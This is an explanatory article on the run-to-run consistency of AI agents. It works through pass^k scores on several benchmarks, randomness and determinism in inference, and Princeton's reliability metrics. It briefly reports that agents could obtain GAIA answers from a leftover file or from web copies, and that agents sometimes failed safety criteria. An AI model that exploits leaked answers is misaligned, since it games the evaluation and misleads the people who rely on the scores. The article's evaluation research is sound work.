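*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 45 audit spreadsheets to complete from the records of invented companies. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 69% of them correctly in single runs, but only 44% in all eight runs.

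The number of runs explains little of this difference. After five runs, Opus 5.5 had already fallen to 48%, a loss of 21 points.

For a single task with success rate p, the drop from the chance of succeeding on one run to the chance of succeeding on all k runs is p − p^k. The drop is zero if the agent always or never solves the task. Over five runs, it is largest at a success rate of about 67%, where it reaches 53 points. A small drop across a whole benchmark therefore means few of its tasks lie in the middle range for that model.

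APIFlow-Bench's design leaves few tasks in that range for a strong model. Before admitting a subtask, Wan and colleagues had a weaker model try it ten times and required at least three successes. An agent can also learn every requirement from the documentation or an error message, so it never has to guess. The simulated services are deterministic, and there is no simulated customer whose wording could vary. On single subtasks, 18 of the 19 models scored between 88% and 97%. Every model failed the same 18 chains on every attempt, which lowers the average score but adds nothing to the drop.

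GPT-5.4-mini attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, so its larger drop must come from the model. It passed 68.5% of single runs, which suggests that it passed only some of its runs on many tasks that were easy for the leading models.

In the audit tasks, each company has an average of 179 files, and a spreadsheet passes only if it meets all of about ten criteria. Opus 5.5 met 95.8% of the criteria. If it met each of ten criteria independently at that rate, it would meet all ten in 65% of runs, close to the 69% that Huang and colleagues observed. The calculation is the same as multiplying success rates over steps. One small mistake can fail a nearly correct spreadsheet, and the mistake may be in a different place on each run.

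Some mistakes involved judgment. Agents accepted a client's own report as proof of payment when they should have checked a bank statement, or filled in a section when the evidence for it was missing. Grading may also add some variation, because a language model grades the entries that a program can't easily match.

Task difficulty varies widely here too. Averaged over 11 models, the pass rate was 95% for checking that the list of journal entries was complete and 4% for accounts receivable, the money that customers owe. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 had nearly the same single-run scores, 28% and 29%. When only tasks passed on every run counted, Gemini's score fell to 20% by the third run and leveled off at 18%, because it completed eight spreadsheets correctly every time. Kimi's score fell to zero.

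These results also depend on how long a model reasons before it acts. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at medium effort in their main comparison, as Li and colleagues did in Thinkingbox. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's single-run score on the audit tasks rose from 44% to 71%, and the cost per run nearly tripled to $8.27.

Thinkingbox provides the best evidence that consistency depends on the tasks. Li and colleagues used the same software to run HumanEval+, a version of OpenAI's short programming problems with more thorough tests. GPT-5.4 solved 93.9% of the problems in single runs and 88.4% in all five runs, while the figures for Opus 5 were 95.2% and 94.5%. Consistency also depends on the model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* repeated the same 50 tasks with several models, and results varied between runs on 18% of the tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least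 consistent.

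## ShellBench and Humanity's First Exam, tests of everyday tasks and simple questions

Two benchmarks released in late November 2026 give repeated-run scores for the leading models. ShellBench tests agents on personal errands, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic, on a computer containing a person's files. Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind, tests models without tools on elementary questions, and its strictest score counts only the questions a model answers correctly every time, in every version.

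### A hundred errands in five harnesses

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench* from more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. They grouped similar requests and had developers build 100 realistic tasks, with emails, receipts, calendars and chat logs. The median workspace has 188 files, and some of them are out of date or contradict each other. A language model grades the results of 90 tasks against a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, and code tests grade the other ten.

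The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, three times per task. They left out one pairing of model and harness, and the rest came to 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, passing 62.5% of single runs. It passed at least one of three runs 75.1% of the time and all three 48.8% of the time. Its three attempts under the same conditions therefore gave a mixture of passes and failures 26.3% of the time. Across all the pairings, results were mixed a third of the time.

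It's hard to say from three runs how Astra would do over twenty. *Thinkingbox* ran that many, but on different tasks. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test of agents on Chinese chess that also used three runs per task, includes a warning against extrapolating to more. Two invented agents show why:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 91.6% on 63.4% of tasks, 12.1% on the rest | 100% on 42.5% of tasks, 56.2% on 35.6%, 0% on the rest |
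| pass@1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| pass@3 | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| pass^3 | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| pass^20 | 11% | 42% |

Both agents match all three of Astra's scores, yet one is almost four times as likely as the other to succeed twenty times in a row. Their pass^20 values are roughly the lowest and highest that the three scores allow.

The choice of harness made little difference on average. Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, each harness's average score was between 42.9% and 45.2%. The harness explains 0.4% of the variation in scores, compared with 95.7% for the model. But these shares depend on which models are compared. Including very weak models increases the variation between models, and among the five best models the harness explains 16.5%.

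For Astra, the harness affected consistency more than single-run success. Its pass@1 ranged from 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, to 65.3% in Pi. Its pass^3 ranged from 37.7% in Claude Code to 54.7% in Codex, an OpenAI harness that shares its name with the 2021 model. Astra and the other two OpenAI models made far more tool calls in Claude Code than in the other harnesses, which may partly explain Astra's lower scores there. But each harness has its own instructions and tools, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

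Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of runs. Astra had the lowest rate, 9.4%. Among runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed at least one safety criterion. In a task about freight bills, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

The 15.7% reflects incomplete answers as well as dangerous ones, because an agent can fail a safety criterion by leaving something out. For example, 79.5% of runs failed a criterion that requires the agent to plan for a child's school pickup, and an answer that never mentions the pickup fails it too. Koc and colleagues reviewed the ten safety criteria that agents failed most often in the 20 tasks meant for publication, and concluded that an agent could fail six of them by omission alone.

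### Choosing a restaurant

In one task, a user named Zainab wants dinner with three friends after work. She asks the agent for a short note that recommends one restaurant, rules out the near-misses, and names "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call." The task includes 180 files. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private party. Baan Thai has a free table, but at the wrong branch. Cicoria costs too much once the service charge is added. Kesar Kitchen has a confirmed booking for four and has noted one friend's shellfish allergy and another's sesame allergy.

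Agents chose Kesar Kitchen in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed all nine criteria. Another 331 failed only because the note didn't name all five required sources: the group chat, the calendar, a spreadsheet of past dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. Giving the restaurant, time and party size doesn't count as naming the booking confirmation.

Pass^3, the chance of succeeding three times in a row, depends heavily here on how success is defined. For a single agent with these pooled success rates, it would be 95% if success meant choosing the right restaurant, 75% if it meant meeting every criterion except the one about sources, and 2.3% under the full rubric.

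Some of the omissions may come from habits the harness encourages. GPT-6.1 Sol failed on source naming alone in eight of nine runs in Codex, but in only one of nine in another harness, OpenClaw.

### Should one missed criterion fail the whole run?

Koc and colleagues use all-or-nothing grading, so a run that misses any criterion fails. This seems reasonable even in the dinner task, where it looks harsh, because Zainab asked for the files. Without them she would have to redo the assistant's work by searching 180 files to check the recommendation, so the assistant wouldn't have saved her much time.

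Partial credit can also be misleading. A note that met eight of nine criteria but sent a friend with a shellfish allergy to a restaurant that cooks with shrimp paste would score 89%. A designer could give the allergy criterion more weight, but would then have to decide how much worse an allergic reaction is than a missing file name. All-or-nothing grading avoids that decision and gives the yes-or-no result that pass^k requires.

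A missing file name and a recommendation for a closed restaurant get the same grade, a drawback that Koc and colleagues acknowledge. As with the audit spreadsheets, a longer rubric makes a task harder to pass. ShellBench's rubrics have five to 13 criteria, so an agent that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 77% of the tasks with the shortest rubrics and 51% of those with the longest. The score therefore depends partly on how finely the task's author divided the requirements.

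Vague requests make this worse. Zainab asked for the files behind the "decisive" call, and a reasonable assistant might think the booking confirmation and the spending record were enough. As with the two credit cards in τ-bench, some apparent inconsistency may come from different readings of an unclear instruction.

Koc and colleagues rescored the same runs to test how much the criteria matter. Astra's single-run score rises from 62.5% to 70.5% without the source criteria, and to 74.7% when the criteria about out-of-date information are also removed. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, rises from 18.8% to 38.4%. Only two pairs of neighboring models swap places in the ranking.

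The order of the harnesses is less stable, with Codex moving from fourth to first and OpenClaw falling from first to fourth. OpenClaw originally led by only a hundredth of a point, though its first place might look suspicious because several of the researchers maintain it. The harnesses' scores are too close for the order to mean much under either set of rules.

All-or-nothing scores seem most useful for deciding whether a person can use the agent's work without checking it. They are a poor guide to how much harm the failures would do. To show that, a benchmark would need to report serious failures separately, and ShellBench's safety criteria only partly do so.

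### When the grader is inconsistent too

GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 models in the comparison, also acted as the judge. To check it, Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing its verdicts. Its decisions matched theirs on 250 of 278 criteria (89.9%). The human grades matched 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 failures. On safety criteria, they matched only 10 of its 17 failures.

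This imbalance matters more under all-or-nothing grading. A good run fails if even one criterion is wrongly marked as failed, while a criterion wrongly marked as passed changes the result only if the run met all the others. But the researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of criteria and verdicts, and nobody graded whole runs by hand, so these figures can't show how many runs got the wrong grade.

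The judge also grades the same work inconsistently. In a separate check, it graded 40 finished pieces of work several times and gave six of them both a pass and a failure. An agent that produced identical work three times could therefore still get mixed results, so some of the 26-point gap between Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 probably comes from the grading.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Humanity's First Exam avoids much of this trouble because its questions have short, definite answers. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

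*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

The main score is family pass^4, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries. That takes sixteen right answers. If the model's success rates on the four questions are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, and its answers are independent, then for that family:

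family pass^4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^4

The benchmark's score is the average over all families. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one in ShellBench, scores highest, at 92.4%. The top five models average 85.8%, although all five score 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success in four tries. The weakest of the 18 models scores 18.6% on family pass^4. Faisal reports 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2.

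Astra answers 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If every answer had that chance of being right, it would give sixteen right answers in a row only 70% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because its errors are concentrated in a minority of families. The task mix has the same effect in *Thinkingbox*.

Across the models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Mistakes about positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason before answering helped much more on text and symbols than on images. This is probably because a model can recheck a sum step by step, but more reasoning doesn't help much if it misread the picture.

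Models can also fail on simple text, or at least they could recently. *Even GPT-5.2 Can’t Count to Five* (January 2026) shows GPT-5.2 failing to work out whether the string 11000 has an even or odd number of ones.

The exam overstates how often models fail at simple things in general, because its designers looked for questions that models get wrong and wanted failures that people would find shocking. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Those models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the following six months.

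Human raters also make mistakes on these questions. At least three of four answered each original question correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. It would be useful to know how often one person gets all sixteen answers right, but we can't calculate that from an average over single answers, just as we can't calculate pass^k from pass@1.

### Asking the same thing in other words

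Repeating an identical question measures only how much a model's answers vary by chance. A model that always output its most likely next word would be almost perfectly consistent on this test, even if a slight rewording made it fail every time.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which small changes that kept a prompt's meaning greatly affected models' performance. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) offers a way to measure this sensitivity. For each question, the researchers estimate the chance that a model answers correctly when the wording is chosen at random. They call the question reliable if the estimate is 100%, absent if it is zero and brittle if it is in between.

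As with repeated runs, two models with the same average can score very differently on this measure. If a model answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, it gets three randomly chosen wordings all right for 50% of questions. If it instead answers each question correctly in half of the wordings, the figure is only 12.5%.

The researchers draw this as a curve. For each threshold t between zero and one, the curve gives the share of questions that the model has at least a probability t of answering correctly. A question that the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly counts at every threshold up to 0.7, so it contributes 0.7 to the average, and the area under the curve equals the model's average score. If two models have the same area and their curves cross once, the model whose curve is higher at thresholds near one does at least as well when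 it must answer correctly under all k wordings of a question, for any k.

A family in Humanity's First Exam is a small sample of this kind, though its variants sometimes change the objects or layout too. Four variants can reveal that a model answers a question unreliably, but they are too few to show that it would answer reliably in every wording.

Kim, Gu and colleagues studied simple math problems whose details can be varied, and found that some models failed systematically: certain versions of a problem kept causing errors. Asking again will probably fix a mistake if the model fails at random one time in five, but probably not if it fails whenever a particular number appears in the problem.

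Accurate answer keys matter a lot when scores are this high. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* describes widespread labeling errors in older benchmarks and argues that these errors hid real failures, because people could blame models' remaining mistakes on bad labels. In Humanity's First Exam, one wrong key among a family's four questions would make a perfect model fail the whole family and lower its score by 0.7 points.

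### From one question to many steps

Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single questions so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also limits what we can infer from them about agents.

They do help set an upper limit on the reliability of a single step. If an agent has to read a total from a photographed receipt, that step can't succeed more often than the model reads the total correctly, unless a tool or a later check helps. An agent that got each step right 97.8% of the time, as Astra does on the exam's questions, would complete 10 steps without an error 80% of the time and 100 steps 11% of the time.

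Those figures aren't a forecast for Astra. Many steps in office work involve only text, where models make fewer mistakes, and the exam's questions are unusually likely to cause errors. A harness can also let the model count or calculate with a program, which the exam doesn't allow. But real steps can be harder in ways the exam doesn't test. Zainab's agent has to find the right email among 180 files before reading it, then notice that it overrules the saved web page.

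The exam also doesn't measure how well a model recovers from errors, because each question ends with the model's answer. Two agents with the same exam score could therefore perform very differently on long tasks if one repaired its errors more often, as in the small model by Wang and colleagues.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) treats recovery as a separate thing to measure in agents, but its controlled tests used only one model and two narrow kinds of task, each run once. Measuring recovery properly would require tasks in which the agent makes a mistake and then has a chance to notice it. In ShellBench, an agent can reopen a file or rewrite its note before finishing, but the grade depends on the finished work, so a run with a repaired mistake gets the same pass as a run without one.

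## Why identical runs differ, and whether newer models vary less

In all these benchmarks, agents passed some tasks on one run and failed them on the next. Part of this variation comes from simulated customers and inconsistent graders, and the rest comes from the agents and the systems they work in.

### From one different word to a different plan

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, choosing more likely tokens more often. So an agent handling the broken kettle might look up the order first in 60% of runs and open the refund policy first in the other 40%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same request should produce the same run.

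Identical runs can differ because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and a change in the batch size can change the order of the additions for each request. The effect on the probabilities is tiny, but it can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied, so an agent's next action can depend on how many other people are using the server.

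The agent's environment also changes. A search can return different results an hour later, a tool can time out, and a screenshot can show a window that hasn't finished loading.

Ambiguous instructions leave the agent with several reasonable options, and a small disturbance can change which one it picks. In the τ-bench task with two credit cards on file, even a slight disturbance could change which card the agent charges. Ambiguity alone causes no variation, since a perfectly deterministic agent would read the instructions the same way every time.

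Small differences grow because each new token depends on everything earlier in the run. Suppose the agent opens the refund policy first in one run, finds that damaged goods require a photo, and asks the customer for one. In another run it opens the order first, finds that the kettle was cheap, and starts the refund. The two runs may have differed at first by a single token, but they now contain different facts and are likely to end differently.

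### Ten runs of 500 programming tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this randomness affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real software projects. The agent edits the code, and unit tests check the repair. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

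The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Running a model at temperature 0 instead of its usual setting did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairings of model and harness. In one harness, Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0.

Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training on programming, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness. The standard deviation of its scores was 1.0 point at both temperatures. Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral, scored about the same at both of its temperature settings.

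A benchmark score can look fairly stable across runs while many individual results change, because most of the changes cancel out in the total. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree on that task with probability 2p(1 − p). If results on different tasks are independent, the variance of a single-run score over N tasks is the average of p(1 − p), divided by N. For 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results, implies that two runs disagree on about 110 tasks.

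Small improvements are therefore hard to detect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two identical agents would differ by at least 2 points in about a third of single-run comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a new model's 2- or 3-point gain over the last may be due to chance.

The number of runs needed follows from the standard deviation, σ. If each of two agents attempts the whole benchmark r times, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of σ√(2/r). A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points, at the usual 5% significance level, needs d to be about 2.8 times that figure. Solving for r gives:

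runs per agent ≈ 16 × (σ / d)²

When σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 3-point improvement takes 4 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, a 2-point improvement takes 9, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These runs would show only that one agent is better on these 500 tasks.

In its better harness, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of single runs. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only 15.5% all five times (pass^5), a gap of 37 percentage points. Devstral-2 passed 63.5% of single runs, and it solved 76.2% of tasks at least once and 49.1% all five times, a gap of 27 points.

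Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token and found that they often first differed within the first few percent of the tokens. The average run made about 31 tool calls, so the split probably tends to come in the first few actions. Neither harness deleted or summarized earlier messages, so every early difference stayed in the model's context. But the first different token may be only a synonym, and the runs may not differ in any way that matters until well after it.

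### Removing the causes one at a time

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigates which causes matter most. It uses OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a computer desktop by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, solved about 36% of the tasks in all ten runs, 42% in some but not all, and 22% in none.

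To test the effect of randomness, the researchers ran three small models three times per task. They then set the temperature to 0 and used software that does the same arithmetic for a request whatever else is in the batch. In a third set of runs they also gave the agent one fixed high-level plan for each task, so that it wouldn't make a new plan every time. Each cell shows pass^1 followed by pass^3:

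| Model | Usual sampling | Deterministic | Deterministic, with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9%, 22.2% | 29.3%, 16.6% | 31.3%, 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6%, 12.5% | 25.9%, 18.0% | 26.2%, 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3%, 15.2% | 29.0%, 20.5% | 26.4%, 16.9% |

Without random sampling, two of the models improved and Qwen3-VL-8B got worse. Surprisingly, the drop from pass^1 to pass^3 hardly changed: it was 10 to 11 points with the usual sampling and 8 to 13 points without it. Most of the remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, where a slightly different screenshot can lead even a deterministic agent to take a different action.

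Larger models were also sensitive to the desktop's appearance. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to it in two of the three runs, pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, though GPT-5's drop could be due to chance. Kimi 2.5 stayed at about 36%.

Next they tested ambiguity. They rewrote the instructions to spell out what the grading program would check, without giving away how to do the task. In a separate experiment, they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry a failed task up to five times. Some agents learned only that they had failed, while others also got an explanation from a simulated user. These are the pass^3 scores:

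| Model | Original | Clarified instructions | Retries without explanation | Retries with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, a clear instruction helped slightly more than five more chances. Kimi gained much more from the retries.

Clearer instructions mainly made GPT-5 right more often. Its single-run score rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, while the drop from pass^1 to pass^3 shrank only from 12.2 points to 10.5. The result therefore doesn't prove that ambiguity causes most inconsistency. The clearer wording also came from the grading program, which a real user doesn't have, although a real user can answer the agent's questions.

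Finally, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues added plans to the clarified instructions and refined the plans over two rounds. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell to 63.2% after the first round and recovered to 66.2% after the second, slightly below where it started. No single change in these experiments made any agent consistent.

### Princeton's four dimensions of reliability

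If variation has so many causes, it may not disappear just because models become more capable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton make this argument in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which divides reliability into four dimensions using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out the same way. Robustness is how well the agent copes when a tool fails, data arrives in a new format or the user words the request differently. The score for each kind of disturbance is the agent's accuracy under it divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

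The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults and on GAIA, which has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and combine what it finds. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then tested five rewordings of each task, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

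Consistency has three parts. For a task with an observed success rate of p, outcome consistency is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, a four-to-one split in either direction scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The model's score is the average over all tasks.

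The researchers separate consistency from accuracy. They consider an agent that fails a task every time just as consistent as one that always passes it, because its user can at least learn not to give it that task.

Trajectory consistency compares the actions in each pair of runs in two ways. The first measure compares how often each type of action occurs. It equals 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two runs have the same mix of actions and largest when they share no type of action. The second compares the order of the actions. For each pair, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and divides by the length of the longer sequence. The score is 1 minus the average of these values.

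Suppose that in one kettle run the agent finds the account, opens the order, reads the policy and issues the refund. In another, it reads the policy first and then does the other three steps in the same order. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the first score is 1. Moving the policy step takes one deletion and one insertion, which is two changes in a sequence of four, so the second score is 0.5.

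Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between successful runs. The researchers divide each resource's standard deviation by its mean, average these ratios to get v, and calculate the score as e^(−v). GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which means the standard deviation was, on average, about half the mean.

The overall consistency score is the average of the three parts, with the two trajectory scores counted as one. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

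### What the trend shows

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The group's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* at Princeton shows the same pattern for the newest models tested, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

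Scores for several of the models appear on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and two more detailed pages, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last column below, calculated from those scores, gives the chance that if one run of a task succeeds, another will too (pass^2 divided by pass^1).

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability | Outcome consistency | Chance a success repeats |
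|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 89% |
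| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 93% |

The Gemini results fit the claim. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, the failure rate on GAIA fell by half, while the gap to a perfect reliability score shrank by less than a fifth, from 0.22 to 0.18. On τ-bench, the failure rate fell by 37% and the reliability gap by 26%.

The two Claude models are another example. Judging by their position on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, accuracy appears to have risen from 68.5% with Opus 4.5 to 73.3% with Opus 4.7, while reliability appears to have stayed about the same, at 0.85 and 0.84.

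GPT-5.5 looks better on τ-bench, where it failed 48% fewer runs than GPT-5.2 and the gap between its reliability score and a perfect score was 42% smaller. But Princeton lists this GPT-5.2 separately from a version set to medium reasoning effort, so the comparison may partly reflect how long each model reasoned. Most of the reliability gain came from predictability, which rose from 0.69 to 0.84, while consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.84.

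Differences of that size on τ-bench could easily be chance. With only 26 tasks, a single task that goes from three successes in five runs to five adds 0.037 to a model's outcome consistency, which is more than the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

### Is the slow progress partly a result of the formulas?

The metrics depend on accuracy more than the researchers intended, and predictability is the clearest case. Its score is one minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent always states 100% confidence, (c − y)² is 1 for each failure and 0 for each success, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence on τ-bench, and the two scores were close. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 82.1% and a predictability of 0.83, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 80.8% and 0.82.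 For these models, a third of the reliability score therefore nearly duplicates accuracy.

This strengthens the claim in one way, since some of the modest gain on τ-bench just reflects higher accuracy. Robustness, which makes up a third of the total, weakens the claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 0.91 for robustness on GAIA and 0.93 on τ-bench, so there was little room for improvement, which would have limited the rise in the average however good the newer models were.

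A model can score high on outcome consistency by failing the same questions every time. The least accurate of the 15 models got only 12.9% of GAIA runs right, but its outcome consistency was 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's, because it failed most questions on every run. A model whose accuracy improves from 13% to 50% will probably become less consistent on this measure, because it will solve more tasks only some of the time. Its consistency will probably rise again as its accuracy approaches 100%. A flat trend over a range of models can hide this fall and rise.

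The comparison changes if we measure the chance that a success repeats, which is 61% for the 12.9% model and 94% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. By this measure, the newer Gemini models are much more dependable than 2.5 Pro on both benchmarks. However, the measure rises with accuracy almost automatically, and would equal the accuracy score if every task were equally hard. It is still useful to someone who has just watched an agent complete a task and wants to know if it will work again, but a researcher studying whether consistency improves by itself needs a measure that removes the effect of accuracy.

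GPT-5.5 is the exception on both measures. It is more accurate on GAIA than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its outcome consistency is lower and it is slightly less likely to repeat a success.

Rabanser and colleagues corrected the outcome formula after four readers pointed out a mistake in the variance calculation. The mistake gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. The group also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file left in the working directory or from copies on the web, and that missing software made them fail every spreadsheet task. The final scores reflect fixes to all of these problems, so they aren't comparable with those in the February preprint, though according to Princeton the overall trend still holds.

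### Other objections

The overall reliability score also depends on how its designers weighted its metrics. Outcome consistency, which is what most people would mean by a consistent agent, makes up only one ninth of the score. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objects that equal weights don't suit every use, since a bank should care more about harmful errors than about varying costs. The reviewer adds that related metrics may count the same quality twice.

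The evidence for the trend also comes from only two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, which can't represent all the work agents do. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency differs even between these two, at 0.60 on one and 0.83 on the other. Each benchmark used a single harness, and a different one might change the trend, since changing the harness in ShellBench moved GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 by 17 points.

The models didn't all run at the same temperature either. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature 0 where they could, but users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings. This could make newer models look less consistent than older ones. The bias is probably small, given how little temperature 0 reduced variation in the other two studies.

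The sharpest disagreement is over whether it matters if an agent reaches the right result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues say it can matter in practice because an agent that works differently each time is harder for a company to audit, and new routes can fail in new ways. But they accept that an agent with several ways to solve a problem may cope better when one is blocked, and they suggest leaving trajectory consistency out where flexibility is useful.

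Leaving out the trajectory scores makes a difference for the Gemini models. From 2.5 Pro to 3.5 Flash on GAIA, outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.84, but the score for the order of actions fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Overall consistency therefore rose only from 0.72 to 0.75. Without the trajectory scores, it would have risen from 0.69 to about 0.77. The newer model varied the order of its actions more but got the same result more often, which is arguably an improvement.

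The trajectory scores also don't distinguish harmless changes of order from dangerous ones. An agent can read the refund policy before or after it finds the customer's account, but it must check for an earlier refund before it issues a new one. Moving that check to the end would lower the score no more than moving the policy step. A rule requiring the check to come before the refund would catch this mistake better than a measure of similarity.

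Even if all the metrics were right, slower progress in reliability might still be fast enough. In *New Paper*, an article about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a straight-line projection of their trend would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They also argue that consistency will stop mattering only when accuracy is near 100%, and that until then two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how useful they are.

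Results on Thinkingbox support that reply, since GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent there than Kimi-K3, although their single-run scores were almost the same. But other results suggest that some newer models vary much less. Astra had mixed results on far fewer Thinkingbox tasks than the older GPT-5.4, and on APIFlow-Bench the leading models lost fewer than four points between pass^1 and pass^5. The Princeton tracker had no results for Astra in late November 2026, so its trend may not reflect some recent improvement.

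## METR's task-length data and the half-life model of failure

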